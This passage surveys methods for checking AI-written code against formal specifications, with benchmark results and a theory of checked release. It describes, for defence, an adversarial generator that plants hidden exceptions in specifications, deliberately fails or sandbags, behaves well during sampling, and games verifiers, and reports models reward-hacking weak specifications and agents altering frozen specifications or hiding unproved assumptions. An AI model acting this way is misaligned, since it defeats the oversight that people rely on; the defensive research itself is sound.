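A single input that satisfies a precondition, such as the list [5, 3, 7], proves that the precondition is satisfiable. A satisfiable precondition can still exclude inputs that the program should handle. *SpecRL* discusses a maximum-finding method whose precondition requires more than one element, which lets the program do anything with [7]. Xie and colleagues use a stricter test, in which a generated precondition and a trusted reference must each imply the other.

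People can also write down facts that ought to follow from the specification and try to prove them. Goldweber and colleagues call these spec-testing proofs. With q for the postcondition, one such fact about the largest-element task is

> ∀r. q([5, 3, 7], r) ⇒ r = 7

The expected answer for a particular list follows directly from the correct postcondition. It does not follow from "r is at least 0", which also allows the wrong answer r = 0. Other expected consequences apply to every list, such as that reordering a list never changes the answer or that adding an element never lowers it. These take more work to prove, but they cover lists that nobody thought to test.

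A failed proof may mean that the specification is wrong or only that the verifier needs more help. Goldweber and colleagues suggest that anyone who suspects the specification should try to prove that it allows a particular bad output. They also built an automatic check for postconditions that do not properly constrain the output in terms of the input. The check targets mistakes like "r is at least 0", which does not refer to the list.

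### Asking the user

All of these checks need somebody who knows what the right answer is. Lahiri argues that only the user can fill that role, so a system should ask the questions whose answers resolve the most ambiguity. TiCoder, a system he helped to develop, has a model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. If the user requests the elements that two lists share, TiCoder may ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers "no" has ruled out repeated elements in the result.

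In a small study with 15 professional developers working on benchmark tasks, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. TiCoder asks the user about disagreements between candidate programs. For the largest-element task, one candidate might return 7 for [5, 3, 7] and another 0, and the user would reject 0. But if every candidate implements the same misreading of the request, there is no disagreement for TiCoder to ask about.

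TiCoder is part of a wider programme that Lahiri calls intent formalization, the automatic translation of informal requests into specifications that a machine can check. These specifications range from a few tests to complete descriptions from which a tool generates the code. Postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. 3DGen, which uses more complete specifications, produced verified parsers for 20 standard network formats from documents written in English. Lahiri considers validating specifications the central bottleneck and acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from benchmark problems without side effects or concurrency.

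### Astrogator and Expecto

Councilman and colleagues want users who cannot program to be able to read the specification itself. Their system, Astrogator, works with Ansible, a language for configuring computers. Its specifications, called formal queries, look like short English commands:

```
install zsh; set default shell for user="dev" to zsh
```

The user confirms the query, and Astrogator compares the query's effects with those of the generated program. A hand-built knowledge base supplies technical details, such as the name of a software package on each operating system, so the user does not need to know them.

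Councilman and colleagues tested Astrogator on 1,260 programs that six models wrote for 21 tasks. It accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones. It accepted the other 70 incorrect programs, so about one in five accepted programs was incorrect. Of those 70, 61 would have worked under assumptions that did not hold in the tests. For example, when the task was to copy a file within a remote machine, programs copied it from the controlling computer, which gives the right result only if that computer holds a file with the same contents.

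Astrogator can list such assumptions for the user to confirm, but the researchers skipped that step in their experiment and wrote the queries by hand. The results therefore measure the verifier, not how well a model would translate requests or how often a user would notice a wrong query. Astrogator also lets programs do things that the query does not mention, such as installing a tool they need. Seven of the accepted programs misused this freedom, some by overwriting a file that they should have created only if it was missing, and an adversarial generator could use it to do much more harm.

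Lee and Heo's system, Expecto, automates the translation. A model first writes a top-level specification, which may use predicates described only in English, and then defines those predicates one at a time. After each step, a solver checks whether the partial specification can still agree with the user's examples, treating the undefined predicates as unknown. In one task, the user's example places a bomb at position (1, 1) of a grid with a single cell. If the model defines valid positions as starting from 0, the solver finds the contradiction before the model writes the rest of the specification.

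| Benchmark | Specifications that met the standard | Best result from the earlier tool, NL2Postcond |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 103 of 164 | 86 |
| APPS (competition problems) | 59 of 127 | 24 |
| Defects4J (Java methods) | 42 of 501 | 14 |

For HumanEval+ and APPS, a specification met the standard if it accepted every right output and rejected more than half of the wrong ones. This standard is lenient, although Lee and Heo report that Expecto's results stayed fairly stable when they made it stricter. On Defects4J, a specification had to accept the passing tests and detect the bug. Of the 501 specifications, 401 accepted the passing tests but were too weak to detect the bug. On APPS, adding three user examples per problem raised the number of specifications that met the standard from 40 to 59.

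Specifications from both systems still need human review, as do those from general-purpose models. The best of the ten models that Xie and colleagues tested wrote an acceptable specification for only 57% of problems.

### Why someone else must own the specification

The checks above are good at finding honest mistakes. Suppose instead that an adversarial author writes this postcondition for the largest-element task:

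- If 7719 is in a, then r = 0.
- Otherwise, r is in a, and no element of a exceeds r.

This specification is exact, and a program that follows it is totally correct.

| Check | "r is at least 0" | The postcondition with 7719 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding to a separate specification | Passes if a named predicate contains it | Passes if a named predicate contains it |
| Known right and wrong outputs | Fails on [5, 3, 7] | Passes unless a test list contains 7719 |
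| Bugs added to the program | Fails | Passes, because any change to an output breaks the proof |
| Satisfiable precondition | Passes | Passes |
| Reordering never changes the answer | Fails | Passes |
| Adding an element never lowers the answer | Fails | Fails, because adding 7719 to [5] changes 5 to 0 |
| Examples shown to the user | Fails once the user sees 0 for [5, 3, 7] | Passes unless an example contains 7719 |

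Only one check in the table is sure to expose the second postcondition, and it works because somebody chose a consequence that the exception violates. An adversarial author who also supplies the tests, consequences or examples can leave out any that would reveal the exception. The author can also give a misleading predicate a reassuring name, or describe the specification to the user in English without mentioning 7719. Councilman and colleagues conclude that nobody can trust a query written by even a non-adversarial model until the user has confirmed it.

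Someone other than the generator must own the specification. The owner decides what it contains, chooses the tests and expected consequences, and reads the formal text instead of the generator's summary. A model may write the first draft, but the owner should finalize the specification before accepting any program for it. Otherwise, a generator that cannot prove its program correct can propose a change to the specification that makes the proof succeed, and present it as a small correction. Any such change needs the same scrutiny as the original.

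For important code, the owner can ask a second author to write a specification independently and then require a proof that the two agree:

> ∀x, o. pre(x) ⇒ (q₁(x, o) ⇔ q₂(x, o))

If only one version contains the exception for 7719, the two are not equivalent, and a list such as [7719] is a counterexample. Equivalence can be difficult to prove. Xie and colleagues judged that current models could not reliably prove it for postconditions, so they test the postconditions with Post2Exe instead. The second author also has to be independent of the first, since another session with the same model may repeat the same misreading or sabotage. Even two honest people who agree on every output may both forget to limit how long the program runs or what it reveals.

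## Proving that a generated program meets the specification

A proof that a program meets its specification must cover every permitted input. Loops are the main obstacle, because the number of passes depends on the input and no fixed list of cases covers them all. The usual remedy is to annotate the loop with an invariant and a variant, which reduce the claim to a few loop-free formulas.

### A worked proof for the largest element

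Let a be a list of n integers, with positions counted from 0. This program scans it:

```
r := a[0]; i := 1;
while i < n do
  if a[i] > r then r := a[i] else skip fi;
  i := i + 1
od
```

On [5, 3, 7], the pair (i, r) is (1, 5) before the first pass, (2, 5) after it and (3, 7) at the end. At each of these moments, r is the largest of the first i elements. The invariant states this for every list:

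> I(i, r): 1 ≤ i ≤ n, r is among the first i elements, and none of them exceeds r.

The variant is n − i, the number of elements still to scan. For [5, 3, 7] it takes the values 2, 1 and 0.

Weakest preconditions turn these annotations into proof obligations. For programs without loops, three rules are enough:

> wp(x := e, Q) = Q with e in place of x
>
> wp(S; T, Q) = wp(S, wp(T, Q))
>
> wp(if b then S else T fi, Q) = (b ⇒ wp(S, Q)) ∧ (¬b ⇒ wp(T, Q))

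Let B be the loop body and Q the postcondition "r is in a, and no element of a exceeds r". The program never changes a, so a still means the original list. There are four obligations:

- **Initialisation:** n ≥ 1 ⇒ wp(r := a[0]; i := 1, I(i, r))
- **Preservation:** I(i, r) ∧ i < n ⇒ wp(B, I(i, r))
- **Exit:** I(i, r) ∧ i ≥ n ⇒ Q
- **Progress:** I(i, r) ∧ i < n ∧ n − i = v ⇒ v > 0 ∧ wp(B, n − i < v)

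For initialisation, substituting the assigned values gives I(1, a[0]). This is true because the prefix of length 1 contains only a[0], which exists because the precondition requires a non-empty list.

For preservation, work backwards through the body. The assignment to i turns I(i, r) into I(i + 1, r), and the conditional turns that into

> (a[i] > r ⇒ I(i + 1, a[i])) ∧ (a[i] ≤ r ⇒ I(i + 1, r))

If a[i] exceeds r, it also exceeds all the earlier elements, so it is the largest of the first i + 1 elements. Otherwise, r is still the largest. Reading a[i] cannot crash, because 1 ≤ i < n.

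When the loop exits, i ≤ n and i ≥ n, so i = n. "The first i elements" then means the whole list, and the invariant becomes the postcondition. Progress holds because n − i is positive while i < n, and each pass lowers it by one.

The invariant therefore holds before the first pass and after every pass, and the loop must end because a natural number cannot decrease forever. This establishes total correctness for every non-empty list.

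### What a wrong program fails

With this invariant and variant, each of the following changes breaks one obligation:

| Change to the program | Obligation that fails | Result on one list |
|---|---|---|
| Start with r := 0 | Initialisation | Returns 0 for [−4, −2] |
| Always set r := a[i] | Preservation | Returns 5 for [7, 3, 5] |
| Loop only while i < n − 1 | Exit | Returns 5 for [5, 3, 7] |
| Never move past the number 7719 | Progress | Runs forever on [5, 7719, 7] |

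Supplying a different invariant cannot make a wrong program meet all four obligations. If any annotations met all four, the argument above would prove the program correct. For example, a generator could claim that r equals a[i − 1] for the program that always sets r to a[i]. Initialisation and preservation then hold, but exit fails because the last element need not be the largest. Nobody therefore needs to trust a model's invariant, as long as the checker derives the obligations itself and refuses unproved assumptions.

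The program that stops making progress at 7719 shows why the variant is needed. When it reaches that number, it changes nothing, so the invariant and the exit obligation both still hold. Without the progress obligation, a checker would prove only partial correctness and accept the program.

In Dafny, the loop and its annotations look like this:

```
while i < |a|
  invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
  invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == r
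  invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= r
  decreases |a| - i
{
  if a[i] > r { r := a[i]; }
  i := i + 1;
}
```

The model writes these lines, and Dafny derives the obligations and passes them to its solver.

### Termination with unbounded choices

Apt's loop with an arbitrary countdown needed the infinite ordinal ω as the first value of its variant. The same difficulty arises if the largest-element program has to wait between elements, for as many steps as a remote server demands:

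```
r := a[0]; i := 1; w := 0;
while i < n do
  if w > 0 then w := w − 1
  else
    if a[i] > r then r := a[i] else skip fi;
    i := i + 1; w := ?
  fi
od
```

As before, `w := ?` sets w to any natural number. The old variant n − i fails because it stays the same while the program waits. No other natural-number variant works for [5, 3, 7], since the server can always make the program take more steps.

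Every strictly falling sequence of ordinals is finite, which is the only property a variant needs. A suitable variant for this loop also uses the ordinals after ω, which are ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, up to ω·2 and beyond:

> ω·(n − i) + w

For [5, 3, 7], the variant starts at ω·2. If the server requires four steps after the first pass, the variant drops to ω + 4, and the waiting passes lower it to ω. The next pass reads the last element, so i = n and the variant is finite, and the loop ends.

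Since the server's choice is demonic, progress must hold for every number w′ it could pick. The pass that reads an element starts with w = 0, so the obligation is

> ∀w′. ω·(n − i − 1) + w′ < ω·(n − i)

This is true because every natural number is below ω. Apt, de Boer and Olderog, in *Verification of Sequential and Concurrent Programs*, cover assignments like `w := ?` directly after well-founded structures, the general term for orderings with no infinite descending sequence.

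Dafny users can give the pair `n - i, w` as the variant for this loop instead of writing ordinals. Dafny compares pairs lexicographically, using w only when n − i is unchanged. If w is a 64-bit machine integer, the single integer (n − i)·2⁶⁴ + w also works. As with the countdown from 2²⁰⁰, neither variant usefully limits the delay, and here an attacker who controls the server can choose how long it lasts.

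### Solvers and interactive provers

Dafny and Verus automate most of the work once the annotations are written, but finding the annotations can take more effort than writing the code. The VeriContest benchmark (Xie et al.) has a median of 33 lines of code and 94 lines of proof per problem, and one problem needs 157 loop invariants. The solver can also fail to prove a true formula. The model then has to add intermediate assertions or lemmas (separately proved facts) until the solver succeeds.

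Interactive provers such as Lean automate less of the proof. A person or model writes it as a series of steps, some of which call automated procedures, and a small program called the kernel checks the result. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), interactive proofs take longer to write than automated ones but can express a wider range of mathematics.

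Lean can also verify programs in other languages. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) translates Rust code and its specification into Lean. Loops become recursive functions, and an arithmetic overflow that would crash the Rust program becomes an explicit failure. Each specification becomes a theorem that, for every permitted input, the translated program returns a result that meets the postcondition.

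One example program reverses the digits of an integer and returns 0 if the reversed number is too large. It moves digits one at a time from a number `cur` to a result `res`. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about 150 lines of Lean in two minutes, using the invariant that `cur` and `res` are non-negative and that continuing the specification's digit-reversing function from their current values gives the expected answer. It found this invariant without seeing the benchmark's Verus proof, which uses nearly the same one.

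The model may fill in only the proof. The theorem and the translated code must stay byte-for-byte identical to what the translator produced. The proof may use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, which also rules out `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

### Proofs that travel with the code

George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code in the 1990s for people who want to run a stranger's program. The recipient publishes a policy, such as "never access memory outside the area provided", and the sender attaches a proof that the program obeys it. The recipient's own software works out from the received code what must be proved, then checks that the proof establishes it. Finding the proof may take the sender days, but checking it is mechanical. If someone alters the program on the way, the proof either fails the check or still shows that the altered program obeys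 the policy.

This arrangement suits code from an adversarial generator, because the recipient needs to trust neither the sender nor the sender's tools. Early systems mostly proved memory safety, but a memory-safe program can still give wrong answers, for example by always returning the first element of a list. A proof shows that the answers are right only if the recipient's policy includes the full specification.

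Serbanuta and colleagues point out a similar advantage of Lean. Anyone can recheck a Lean proof from its file, whereas a Verus pass relies on a solver's result that nobody can recheck outside Verus. But their theorems are about the Lean translation, so a recipient who runs the Rust program must also trust the translator. They tested the translator by running 105 translated programs on 19,555 cases, and every output matched the Rust program's. This is good evidence that the translator is correct, though the tests could have missed a mistranslation that matters only on rare inputs.

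### Stepwise refinement

Refinement can also produce the proof and the program together. The author starts from the specification and replaces it piece by piece with code, using rules that preserve correctness. For the largest-element task, one rule splits the specification into two smaller tasks:

1. Starting from a non-empty list, establish I(i, r).
2. While i < n, preserve I(i, r) and lower n − i.

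The rule applies because I(i, r) and i = n together imply the postcondition. The author can now prove this implication, called the exit obligation, before any code exists. A model could then fill in each part separately. If it fills the loop body with `r := a[i]; i := i + 1`, the proof of that step fails, but the rest of the development remains valid.

Cai, Hou and colleagues presented a system of this kind, Refine4LLM, at the 2025 POPL conference. It refines a formal specification by such rules, uses the results to prompt a language model for code, and verifies the code. This makes failures easier to locate, but somebody still has to find the invariant, which is usually the hard part.

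### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents some errors while the model is writing. A language model produces text in short units called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The decoder sets the probability of each invalid token to zero, rescales the others and draws from them. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, define validity through a prefix checker P. For a language L, meaning a set of permitted programs, and a partial program c,

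> P(c) is true exactly when ∃w. (c followed by w) ∈ L

If generation finishes, the program is in L, so the guarantee covers only the properties that define L. If L contains all programs with correct syntax and types, the decoder permits the incorrect program `return a[0]` for the largest-element task. Making L the set of correct programs would still require a proof, because the decoder would have to check whether the finished program meets the specification before allowing the model to stop.

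Most constrained decoders enforce only syntax or a limited set of typing rules. Supporting all of Rust would mean reproducing much of a compiler with over 600,000 lines of code. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) go further by working with a small typed language, sLua. Their parser tracks which variables are in scope and their types, so the model can use only names that exist and values of the right type. By further restricting the language and carefully designing the programming interface, they also guarantee that scripts for a video game terminate and run without errors, but not that a script does what the game's designer asked for.

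Constrained decoding also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which providers of closed models do not usually give. A hostile provider could falsely claim to use it. The recipient can guard against this by running an ordinary parser and type checker on the finished program, which gives the same assurance about syntax and types, although constrained decoding reduces the number of failed attempts.

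Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues get a similar saving without access to the probabilities. Their tool completes a half-written Rust program with placeholders, runs the normal compiler on it and sends any error message to the model. In tests with seven models, this reduced compilation errors and improved functional correctness in most combinations of model and task, compared with waiting for the finished code.

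| Method | What it can prove | What runs automatically | What the model supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny and Verus | The full specification | Deriving the obligations and searching for proofs | Code, invariants, variants, assertions and lemmas |
| Lean | Anything its logic can express about the program or its translation | Routine steps and the final check | Code and the rest of the proof |
| Proof-carrying code | The recipient's policy | Deriving the obligations and checking the proof | Code and a complete proof |
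| Stepwise refinement | The full specification | Checking the conditions on each step | Code for each part, and often the invariant |
| Constrained decoding | Syntax, scopes and types, and in restricted languages termination | Filtering tokens | Code only |

### How often models succeed

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave nine models formal specifications and asked for both code and a proof that the code meets them, a task they call vericoding. Each model usually had five attempts per task and saw the error messages from its earlier attempts.

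| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.2% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

No single model reached the figures in the last column, which are the ones people usually quote. The languages also differed in more than difficulty. Verus requires proofs about machine-level details such as overflow, and the models had trained on Lean mostly as a tool for mathematics. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications poorly translated from another language.

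Weak specifications can also distort training. Tan trained open models to write Dafny, using the verifier's verdict as the reward. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were exploiting gaps in the specifications. After he removed the vulnerable tasks, a new training run raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

Harder proofs were still difficult for the best models in spring 2026. VeriContest has about a thousand problems from programming competitions. Given the correct code and specification, GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable Verus proof on its first attempt for 13.82% of them. On 200 of the problems, it succeeded on 48.5% after ten rounds of repair using the verifier's error messages, but on only 20.5% with ten independent attempts.

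In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 Lean theorems derived from the benchmark. The run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792, with a median of $1.20 per proof. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, proved all 50 of the theorems that had taken Opus longest, even at its lowest effort setting. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model, proved none of the theorems it tried from a sample of ten.

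The 14% and 100% success rates come from tests run under different conditions. For the 100% result, Opus could submit each proof up to 40 times, run Lean freely in between, and draw on worked examples and its own earlier proofs. The company that makes the verifier also ran the evaluation. It had to restate every specification for its own tool, and a restatement that was accidentally weaker would be easier to prove. Test suites confirmed 658 of the 1,007 restated specifications. For 178 of the others, Serbanuta and colleagues reviewed only a sample of 40 and found none that were wrong or weakened.

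They also ran Opus 5.5 on the benchmark's own Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. This is a fairer comparison with GPT-5.5, although the reference proofs had been public since May and Opus may have seen them in training. It could not have memorized Lean proofs of these theorems, because none had existed. The two runs are strong evidence that current models can prove short programs correct, at least when they are given a correct program and a good specification.

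A model that writes both the program and its proof may choose a program that is easy to verify but slow. In *AxDafny* (2026), an agent produced verified Dafny programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competition problems. After translation into Python, only 6 of the 52 passed the competition's tests, while 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. The translation may have caused some of the slowness, but the specifications evidently did not require programs to be fast enough for the competition.

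### When the model also writes the specification

VeriContest's end-to-end task gives the model only the English description. The model's code must pass the tests, its specification must pass the benchmark's checks for agreement with the trusted one, and Verus must accept its proof.

| First attempt | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Code from the description | 97.51% | 95.43% |
| Code from the formal specification alone | 77.44% | 77.24% |
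| Specification from the description | 57.16% | 27.24% |
| Proof, given code and specification | 13.82% | 12.52% |
| All three, from the description | 6.76% | 3.58% |

The end-to-end rates are low mainly because a single attempt has to succeed at code, specification and proof. If these successes were independent, GPT-5.5 would achieve all three on about 7.7% of the problems (0.9751 × 0.5716 × 0.1382) and Opus 4.7 on 3.3%, which are both close to the measured rates.

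It also suggests that with perfect proofs and no other change, GPT-5.5 would reach about 56%, and its specifications would cause nearly all the remaining failures. This estimate is rough because a model's own code and specification may be easier or harder to prove than the benchmark's.

Vempaty and colleagues found the same loss at a later stage. Of their system's 6,870 attempts at VeriContest's LeetCode problems, 22.5% produced a fully verified program, but only 7.79% also passed the hidden tests and the checks on the specification. GPT-5.5's corresponding figure in the original evaluation was 5.51%, but the procedures differed too much to rank the two systems.

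When someone other than the generator owns the specification, the proof rates are more relevant than the end-to-end rates. The model must then write code from a formal specification, which in spring 2026 was harder for models than working from English. A common mistake was copying types that exist only in Verus specifications, such as unbounded integers, into executable code. The compiler rejects such code, so the mistake uses up attempts but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

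### Systems with many files

Functions in real software depend on one another, and so do their proofs. Suppose a program stores a list and its largest element m, to avoid scanning the list each time it needs m. Every function that changes the list has to preserve the invariant "m is the largest element of the list". Adding an element takes one comparison, but removing one may require a new scan. If the function that removes elements does not preserve the invariant, proofs elsewhere that rely on the invariant no longer hold. A model working on one function at a time may not detect that other functions need this invariant.

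Models already do well on individual proofs taken from large systems. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) contains proof tasks from real Rust projects. Claude Opus 4.5 solved between 83% and 100% of the tasks in each project, at an average cost of $1.86 to $32.87 per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 81% of the ordinary tasks but only 57% of a version without the lemmas. On small standalone algorithms, it solved 92% with the lemmas and 74% without them. Finding the right lemmas is therefore a large part of the work, especially in systems.

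Building and proving a whole repository is harder. *Vero* (2026) has 43 multi-module projects in Lean, based on real repositories, for which an agent must write both the code and the proofs. The strongest agent met over 80% of the individual specifications, but it failed to discover invariants that several modules share, to build the libraries of lemmas that deeper specifications need, and to keep whole repositories consistent and buildable. A high rate for individual specifications can also be misleading about whole systems. If a system had 20 specifications and an agent met each one independently 80% of the time, it would meet all 20 only about 1% of the time.

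Tan's preliminary results on Dalek-Bench, a set of Lean tasks from a widely used cryptography library, were also weak. The verified Djinnlang compiler, with more than 2,000 obligations, is an encouraging exception. However, its developers wrote the specification themselves and worked closely with the model. Serbanuta and colleagues do not yet know how far their VeriContest result applies to the software they verify for customers, for which they must write specifications from scratch.

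## What acceptance by a checker guarantees for an unknown generator

A checker's acceptance guarantees the same thing whichever model wrote the proof, even though how often models find proofs changes with each new model. GenOS, Priami's mathematical model of AI coding workflows, makes this argument precise.

### The release guarantee

In a GenOS workflow, the generator produces a program c for a specification s, and the checker examines the pair. The workflow then either releases c or asks the generator for a repair, usually with the checker's error messages attached. The theorem has two premises:

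Guarded release means that the workflow releases a program c for a specification s only if the checker has accepted the pair (s, c). Soundness means that if the checker accepts (s, c), then c meets s. If both conditions hold, every program that the workflow can release meets its specification.

If a run releases a program c for a specification s, then the checker accepted (s, c) earlier, by guarded release, and so c meets s, by soundness. Neither step of this proof depends on the generator's distribution or the repair strategy, so the result holds even if the generator reads the checker's source code between attempts.

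Guarded release is the easier premise to break by accident, even with a sound checker. If a team's workflow releases the last candidate with a warning after ten rejections, an adversarial generator can get an incorrect program released by failing ten times. The premise also fails if a formatting tool or another agent edits the program after the checker has accepted it. And because acceptance applies to a program paired with a specification, a program accepted for "r is in the list" has no guarantee under the full largest-element specification.

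Test suites and models that grade code are not sound checkers. Priami notes that they usually justify only a weaker, probabilistic claim.

### Whether anything gets released

A checker that rejects everything satisfies the theorem, so Priami treats progress separately. Suppose that after any series of failures, the next attempt succeeds with probability at least p. The probability that n attempts all fail is a product of n conditional probabilities, each at most 1 − p, so

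> Pr(no acceptance in n attempts) ≤ (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.2 and n = 10, this is about 0.11, and 21 attempts bring it below 1%. The attempts need not be independent, but the chance of success must stay at least p after every possible history of failures. An average success rate can hide violations of this condition. For example, if a model finds the right approach immediately in 20% of runs and otherwise repeats the same mistake forever, ten attempts all fail 80% of the time, not 11%. Priami therefore recommends measuring success separately for different failure histories.

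The guarantee covers the programs the workflow releases but does not ensure that it releases any. An adversarial generator can prevent every release by never sending an acceptable program. It could also send correct programs for months and then fail on the day an urgent security patch is due, and its owner could say that the proof was too hard.

A failed attempt is informative only if something is known about p, the probability that the generator proves a true claim. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* models an honest prover as one that proves a true claim with some probability and never proves a false one, because the checker is sound. If that probability is at least 0.2 on every attempt, 21 failures are good evidence that the claim is false. If the prover is adversarial, the failures are not evidence either way. In practice, one can limit the number of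 attempts and then turn to another generator or a person, whose program must pass the same check.

The adversary can also block progress by sending a proof that keeps the checker running indefinitely. The checker can reject any proof that exceeds a time limit without losing soundness. *Keel* (2026), a proof checker designed to run inside the Linux kernel, also has machine-checked proofs that its running time and memory use are linearly bounded.

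### When the checker is sometimes wrong

Suppose the checker runs a million random tests, and a program returns the largest element of a list unless the first element is one particular 64-bit number. If the tests choose that element uniformly at random, the chance that any of them uses that number is about 10⁶/2⁶⁴, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Trying every value at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years, and this would cover only one position in the list. Passing the million tests shows that the program rarely fails on random lists, but this gives little protection if the generator's owner can choose the list.

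Other checkers make mistakes at a measurable rate. If a checker accepts 1% of wrong programs, independently on each attempt, then 100 wrong attempts produce at least one acceptance with probability

> 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

GenOS allows for imperfect checkers. If the probability of a false acceptance is at most β, the probability of an unsafe release is also at most β. But β has to cover the whole workflow, including every retry, so it can be far higher than the false acceptance rate for one attempt.

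Retrying is risky even with an honest generator. The risk grows with the difficulty of the task, and people are most likely to leave a model retrying on difficult tasks. Suppose a checker accepts every correct program and 1% of wrong ones, and the workflow retries until a program passes. If 20% of attempts are correct, about 4% of released programs are wrong, but that rises to about 91% if only 0.1% of attempts are correct.

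The 1% figure is meaningless for an adversarial generator, because it depends on which wrong programs the checker sees. Councilman and colleagues built a verifier that identified incorrect code from ordinary models in 92% of cases. An adversary with its own copy of that verifier could search privately for a wrong program that the verifier accepts and submit only that one.

### An estimate that needs an honest sample

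Some methods estimate a generator's error rate without any specification. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, compare programs that a model writes for the same task. Let Π₁ and Π₂ be two programs drawn independently from one generator, X a random input and f the correct function. Then

> incoherence = Pr(Π₁(X) ≠ Π₂(X))
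>
> error = Pr(Π₁(X) ≠ f(X))
>
> incoherence ≤ 2 × error

The inequality holds because at least one of two different outputs must be wrong, and each program is wrong with the same probability. If pairs of programs disagree 10% of the time, the probability of error is at least 5%. The argument assumes that each input has only one correct output. Two correct programs that find a position of the largest element in [7, 3, 7] may return 0 and 2, and this disagreement would wrongly count as evidence of an error.

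Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval, usually with ten programs and 1,000 inputs per task. Incoherence, or disagreement among the programs, revealed 69% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. Ranking the models by incoherence gave nearly the same order as testing them against known solutions. But where the programs never disagreed, the mean error was still 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. Even a non-adversarial model can make the same mistake in every program, and comparing the programs then doesn't reveal it.

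An adversarial generator can deliberately keep its incoherence at zero by always sending the program that returns the first element, even though that program gives the wrong answer for two-thirds of randomly ordered lists of three different numbers. The inequality still holds, but it only bounds the error below by zero. As with any estimate from samples, the generator can also send correct programs during sampling and a different program afterward.

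### Replacing a prompt or a model

Teams often reword prompts and switch models, and most of GenOS concerns how much such a change can affect the results. Priami begins with an observer, which specifies what counts as a difference. One observer might record only a program's return value, while another also records whether the program changed its input. Outcomes that the observer cannot distinguish belong to the same class. The distance between two distributions is their total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all classes.

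Each step of a workflow, such as interpreting the prompt or generating code, can add to the distance. A step's defect is the largest distance between its results for two inputs that the observer treats as equivalent. Priami proves that

> final distance ≤ initial distance + the sum of the steps' defects

The probability of any event that the observer can distinguish changes by at most the final distance. For example, if a new prompt starts at distance 0.01 from the old one and three steps have defects of 0.01 each, the probability of a release changes by at most 0.04.

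In Priami's example, a prompt asks for a sorted copy of a list, and the workflow releases a program 60% of the time. A slightly different prompt leads 5% of the time to a specification for sorting the original list in place. The distance between the two prompts' results is 0.05 for specifications, 0.0275 for programs and 0.005 for the checker's verdicts, so the new prompt leads to a release at least 59.5% of the time. A sound checker already ensures that released programs are safe, so such bounds help to predict progress.

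Without a sound checker, stability is not evidence of correctness, since a model can return the same wrong program for every prompt. A checker that accepts every program is also perfectly stable. A workflow can also be correct but unstable, releasing only correct programs even though a small rewording of the prompt greatly changes how many attempts it needs. Priami recommends reporting stability and correctness separately.

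Priami's formula requires nearly 30,000 samples from each prompt to estimate one distance to within 0.05 with 95% confidence when there are five classes. The samples are valid only if the service does not change its behavior in response to earlier calls, which nobody can assume of an adversarial generator. Priami tested the theory on hand-built distributions instead of a language model, so his results do not show how large the defects are in practice.

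### What still has to be trusted

Soundness depends on everything that produces the verdict. The trusted base includes a specification that the generator cannot alter, a guarantee that the proof contains no unproved assumptions, the verifier, the compiler, and the link between the program that was proved and the one that runs. This base can be large even in a system built to minimise it. In Philipp's system, agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle (another proof assistant) and Rust, of which people review about 5,100 lines of specification. About 8,500 more lines of parsers, drivers and output code are trusted without human review, in addition to the compilers and proof tools.

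Protecting the specification is difficult if the generator can run commands on the same machine. Philipp's system blocked agents from changing frozen specifications with their editing tools, but in a test, ordinary shell commands changed the same files. He closed that gap, but the guards still run under the agents' own account, and an agent could bypass them by writing files another way. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark in which models try to prove conjectures in Lean, separates the model from the specification more firmly. The model works in one container, and Comparator, a checker designed for submitters who cheat, runs in another with its own copy of the statement. Comparator also compares every definition on which the statement depends, because otherwise a generator could leave the postcondition `IsLargest(a, r)` untouched and redefine `IsLargest` as always true.

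Unproved assumptions are easy to hide from a tool that only searches the program's text. Philipp's scanner missed an `assume(false)` in an included file with an unusual extension, and another bypass split across two lines. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) describes an audit that read the list of a proof's axioms from the build log. The submitted file could forge that list, and the audit accepted a proof of a false statement. The developers replaced the audit with an independent program that inspects the proof's dependencies directly.

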